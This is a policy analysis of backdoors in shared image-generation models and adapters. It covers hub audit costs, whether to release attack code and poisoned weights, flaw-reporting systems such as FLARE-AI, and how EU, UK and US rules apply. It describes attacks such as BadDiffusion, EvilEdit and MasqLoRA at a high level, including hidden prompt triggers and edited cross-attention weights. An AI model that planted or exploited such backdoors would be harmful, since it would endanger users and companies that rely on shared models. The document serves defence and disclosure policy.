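No one has confirmed a learned backdoor in a public image model. That may be partly because people have looked so little, but it is still a reason to deal with exposed servers and malicious files before spending heavily on audits of weights. At $5 each, auditing the roughly 3.3 million public model repositories on Hugging Face would cost more than $16 million, and most of them probably have few users.

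False alarms would harm innocent people. If a hub audited 100,000 adapters, ten of which had backdoors, and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean ones, the creators of about 2,000 clean adapters would come under suspicion. Large companies could appeal and supply records, but a hobbyist might stop sharing. Requiring every publisher to prove their legal identity would also drive away people who have good reasons for using a pseudonym. OMS does not require this, because it also accepts keys that publishers make themselves.

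Strict rules can also backfire if people switch them off. RunDiffusion's *How to Edit your ComfyUI Security Settings* (2025), from a company that hosts ComfyUI, shows customers how to relax the plug-in manager's settings because the defaults block many plug-ins. ComfyUI has also had to balance safety against disruption. In January 2025, it planned to give plug-in developers three months to remove code that could run arbitrary commands and six months to stop installing packages at runtime. One reader objected that this would leave dangerous plug-ins available for months and said ComfyUI should ban them immediately.

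These objections are strong when applied to compulsory audits of every upload, but much weaker for safeguards that place almost no burden on creators. Hubs could make safetensors the only format they deliver by default, as Arc en Ciel nearly does, and publish hashes and signatures wherever creators supply them. They could then prioritise behavioural audits by how many people use each file. Auditing the 10,000 most popular adapters at $5 each would cost $50,000, which a large hub could afford. If a result is suspicious, a person should review the file and the creator should have a chance to respond. Hubs should remove a file immediately only if it contains malware or a trigger that the reviewers have reproduced.

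## Publishing attacks, reporting flaws and legal duties

Someone who finds a hidden trigger in a shared adapter has to decide whom to tell. A researcher who invents a new kind of backdoor has to decide how much to publish, because code that lets defenders test their methods can also help attackers. Few AI rules address either decision.

### What attack researchers publish

Researchers often release the code for their attacks. Of five well-known attacks sampled, four have public code, and a release was promised for the fifth.

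| Attack | Code | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | Public | Its own paper |
| BadT2I | Public | The MasqLoRA paper |
| Personalisation | Public | The MasqLoRA paper |
| EvilEdit | Public | The MasqLoRA paper |
| MasqLoRA | Promised | Its own paper |

Chou and colleagues published BadDiffusion's code on IBM's GitHub account. Lyu and colleagues say they reran BadT2I, EvilEdit and the personalisation attack from their official code releases. These examples probably overstate how often researchers release code, because teams tend to compare their work with attacks whose code they can get.

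The count covers only code releases. A team can release code without publishing backdoored weights, warning a model hub or writing an ethics statement, so the table doesn't show how common those three practices are.

Withholding code doesn't necessarily stop other people from using an attack. The MasqLoRA paper includes the algorithm and the main training settings, so a capable programmer could probably rebuild the attack without the promised code.

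### Why ordinary disclosure fits badly

In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately and waits for a fix before publishing the details. This suited the Diffusers flaws, because Hugging Face could correct its own library before Zafran described the attacks. It doesn't suit a general method such as EvilEdit, in which the attacker edits a model's cross-attention weights, because no developer can issue a patch that stops people from editing their own copies.

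| Discovery | Who can act | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in a loading library | The library's developer | A corrected version |
| Backdoor in one adapter | The hub and the publisher | Removal, and a warning to people who downloaded it |
| Backdoor in a popular base model | The hub and everyone who adapted the model | Tests of every descendant |
| General attack method | No single organisation | Better detectors and audits |

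Removing even a single infected file is a less complete fix than a software update. A hub can delete the file and use its hash to find identical copies, but people who already downloaded it will still have it. Models fine-tuned from it have different hashes and may still contain the backdoor.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting problems with AI. They define a flaw as conditions or behaviour that allow someone to violate a policy on safety, security or unwanted effects. The definition draws partly on a 2025 paper by Longpre and others, and it is broad enough to include a backdoor that nobody has activated.

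Four of the 12 reporting systems accept reports only about the products of the company that runs them (Anthropic, Google or OpenAI). The other eight cover any AI system, but two of them accept only reports of incidents that have already happened. That leaves six for someone who finds a dormant backdoor in a community-made image model. Several of those are databases, which can record the problem but can't remove the file.

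The systems also differ in the information they require and how they handle it. The shortest form has seven fields and the longest has 53. Only three of the 12 accept anonymous reports, and eight coordinate with other organisations. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors whose models could have the same flaw, so the finder usually has to contact each organisation separately. For a backdoored base model, that could mean contacting several hubs and hundreds of hobbyists.

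FLARE-AI, which Hugging Face helped to develop, is an open-source form that can send one report to many developers, security agencies and databases. The first questions are whether the flaw has caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Someone reporting a lighting adapter that turns a car into a cat might answer yes to just the second question, and would then see questions about possible attackers. Only six fields are compulsory, but a hub would also need the file's hash, the base model and the trigger to reproduce the fault.

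The FLARE-AI form doesn't yet cover flaws that pass from one model to another through fine-tuning or shared training data, as backdoors can. Longpre and colleagues leave these to future work. They also haven't yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs.

Flaws in image generators can be harder to report because possessing child sexual abuse material can be a crime, even when it is evidence of a flaw. FLARE-AI directs people to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting reports that involve this material, and few of the other reporting systems offer any guidance. Someone who suspects that a backdoor produces such material should not generate more images to check.

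### The case for releasing attack code

Defenders need attacks to test against. Li and colleagues could test NDDL against MasqLoRA in the year that attack appeared. Chou, who led the BadDiffusion study, helped develop the Elijah defence within about a year of it. A team without the original code has to rebuild an attack from the paper, and a faulty copy may be easier to detect than the real attack, which would make the defence look better than it is.

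Public code also helps researchers check each other's results. When two teams report different success rates for an attack, as happened with EvilEdit, they can at least rule out a difference in implementation by running the same code.

Chou and colleagues present their results as a warning about the misuse of diffusion models, and Lyu and colleagues argue that adapters urgently need dedicated defences. Both are good reasons to publish a demonstration, but researchers could give the same warning by publishing only results and example images. The need to test defences is therefore a stronger reason to release working code.

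Longpre and colleagues also call for legal protection for researchers who act in good faith. Without it, someone who tests a suspicious model might decide it is safer not to report what they find.

### The case for delay or partial release

Attack code is easy to reuse, and for an attack as simple as EvilEdit, having the code removes most of the remaining work. Defenders are slower because a detector protects users only once a service installs it. NDDL did well against MasqLoRA, for example, but it doesn't protect people who download adapters from a hub that doesn't test for hidden triggers.

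Longpre and colleagues also object to people who post jailbreaks irresponsibly on social media, and warn that a central collection of unfixed flaws could attract attackers. They ask policymakers to consider how the timing of disclosure affects both the incentive to do security research and the prevention of harm.

Delaying publication is useful only if somebody uses the time. Three months' notice of EvilEdit would not have led to a patch, but a model hub could have used sample files to develop an audit. If no hub was working on one, the delay would mainly have held back defence researchers. Secrecy is also less effective when AI agents can work out their own edits, as they did in Dabholkar and colleagues' experiments.

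Backdoored weights call for more caution than code. A finished checkpoint takes no skill to use, and anyone who has it could rename it and upload it as an ordinary model. Researchers still have a good reason to share such files, since they can compare detectors more fairly if every team tests them on the same files. They can reduce the danger by choosing a harmless target, such as a cat, and by giving the files only to people who explain why they need them. Restricting access would make the work harder for some independent researchers.

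On balance, publishing code for general attacks is worthwhile because it helps testing, provided the code uses harmless targets and the hubs get advance notice. But someone who finds a backdoored file already in circulation should keep its trigger private until the hub has removed the file, because strangers could otherwise activate the backdoor on any service that uses the model. Publishing the trigger then would help people who still have a copy to test it.

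### Binding rules and voluntary guidance

Of the main EU, UK and US documents on this subject, only the EU's are binding. The UK government's AI cyber security code, published in January 2025, is voluntary. NIST's 2025 taxonomy defines types of attack but creates no legal duties. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another US House committee published a report on Chinese models with downloadable weights, but its recommendations are not binding.

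| Rule or document | Binding? | Date | Legal effect on community-made image models and adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 15 of the EU AI Act | Yes | Starts 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Indirect, if a company uses one to build a high-risk system |
| EU ban on systems that generate certain sexual images | Yes | Started 2 December 2026 | Direct in some cases, even for open-source systems |
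| EU duties for general-purpose models | Yes | Started 2 August 2025 | Some large base models, but almost no adapters |
| NIST taxonomy | No | Published 2025 | None |
| UK AI cyber security code | No | Published January 2025 | None |
| US House report | No | Published 20 November 2026 | None |

### Article 15 and poisoned models

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Their security measures must address, "where appropriate", data poisoning, which manipulates the training data, and model poisoning, which manipulates "pre-trained components used in training" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*).

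These definitions cover several of the known attacks. If a company trains a high-risk classifier on pictures from a backdoored generator, as in Data-Chain Backdoor, the marked pictures are poisoned data. If the company fine-tunes a backdoored checkpoint, the checkpoint is a poisoned component. A backdoored checkpoint that the company runs without further training fits the wording less well, but Article 15 also mentions "model flaws". NIST uses "model poisoning" more loosely, so companies should check which meaning applies in a given document.

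None of these duties applies yet. The first were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include some biometric systems, and on 2 August 2028 for products under the safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

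Many classifiers will remain outside Article 15 even then. The amended Act does not treat a system as a safety component if its only use is quality control unrelated to safety, so a classifier that only records damage to parcels would probably not be high-risk.

Article 15 also does not apply directly to some safety-critical systems. The Act leaves cars mainly to separate vehicle laws, so the article would not directly require a carmaker to protect a traffic-sign classifier from an attack such as TEMPO-Diffusion. The 2026 regulation extended this approach to machinery, but it requires the European Commission to add matching requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

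Article 15 doesn't specify a test for backdoors. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets the Act as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance, and aims to help people who write standards and benchmarks. Their choice of metrics will matter because a benchmark that measured only average accuracy would probably miss a backdoor.

The company that provides the high-risk system must meet these requirements, even if the backdoor came from a hobbyist's adapter. Suppliers normally have to agree in writing what information and technical help they will give such a company. The European Union exempts people who publish components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A company that downloads an adapter published under such a licence therefore can't use this rule to demand the hobbyist's training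 records.

### EU rules for shared models

Providers of large base models have separate duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language, images or video. Its provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The provider must also supply technical documentation, unless the model is open-source and meets certain conditions.

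These duties could help someone investigate where a model came from, but they don't include searching for backdoors. The Act requires adversarial testing and cybersecurity protection only for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Fines became possible in August 2026, and models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

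Under the European Commission's guidelines on the EU's AI Act, someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²³ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²² operations. A graphics processor performing 10¹⁴ operations a second would need more than ten years to reach it, so hobbyists who make adapters are almost certainly exempt. The Commission notes that its guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

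The Act also exempts some open-source AI systems. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* explains that the exemption does not cover high-risk systems or those that fall under Articles 5 or 50. Article 50 includes systems that generate synthetic images, according to A&O Shearman's *Zooming in on AI*. Providers of open-source image generators may therefore have to mark the output as artificial, but this mark does not reveal a backdoor.

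Article 5 is more relevant to a backdoor with a harmful target. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies to providers whose systems are intended to produce such material, or whose systems lack reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without major technical changes.

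If an attacker publishes an image generator that makes these images whenever a prompt contains a hidden phrase, the ban would probably apply, because the attacker intended that result. A company that unknowingly offered the same generator to customers could argue that it could not have foreseen the result, but this argument would weaken once somebody reported the trigger. A customer who typed the phrase by accident would not break the rule, because the ban on use covers only people who mean to generate these images.

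The ban less clearly covers an adapter on its own. It applies to AI systems, and an adapter can't generate anything until someone attaches it to a model.

### The US report on Chinese models

The House Homeland Security Committee report finds that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. It also warns that the models' behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". A learned backdoor would fit that description, although the warning is about the limits of testing and is not an allegation that anyone planted one.

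*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) is mainly concerned with uses of AI other than image generation. Its main examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind the Cursor coding tool. They used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and inventory.

The report's recommendations include sharing information about threats and finding out which models organisations are running. Both would also help against backdoored image models, wherever they come from. A rule that depended only on the base model's country of origin would miss an attack such as MasqLoRA, which puts the backdoor in an adapter that anyone could make for a clean American or European model.
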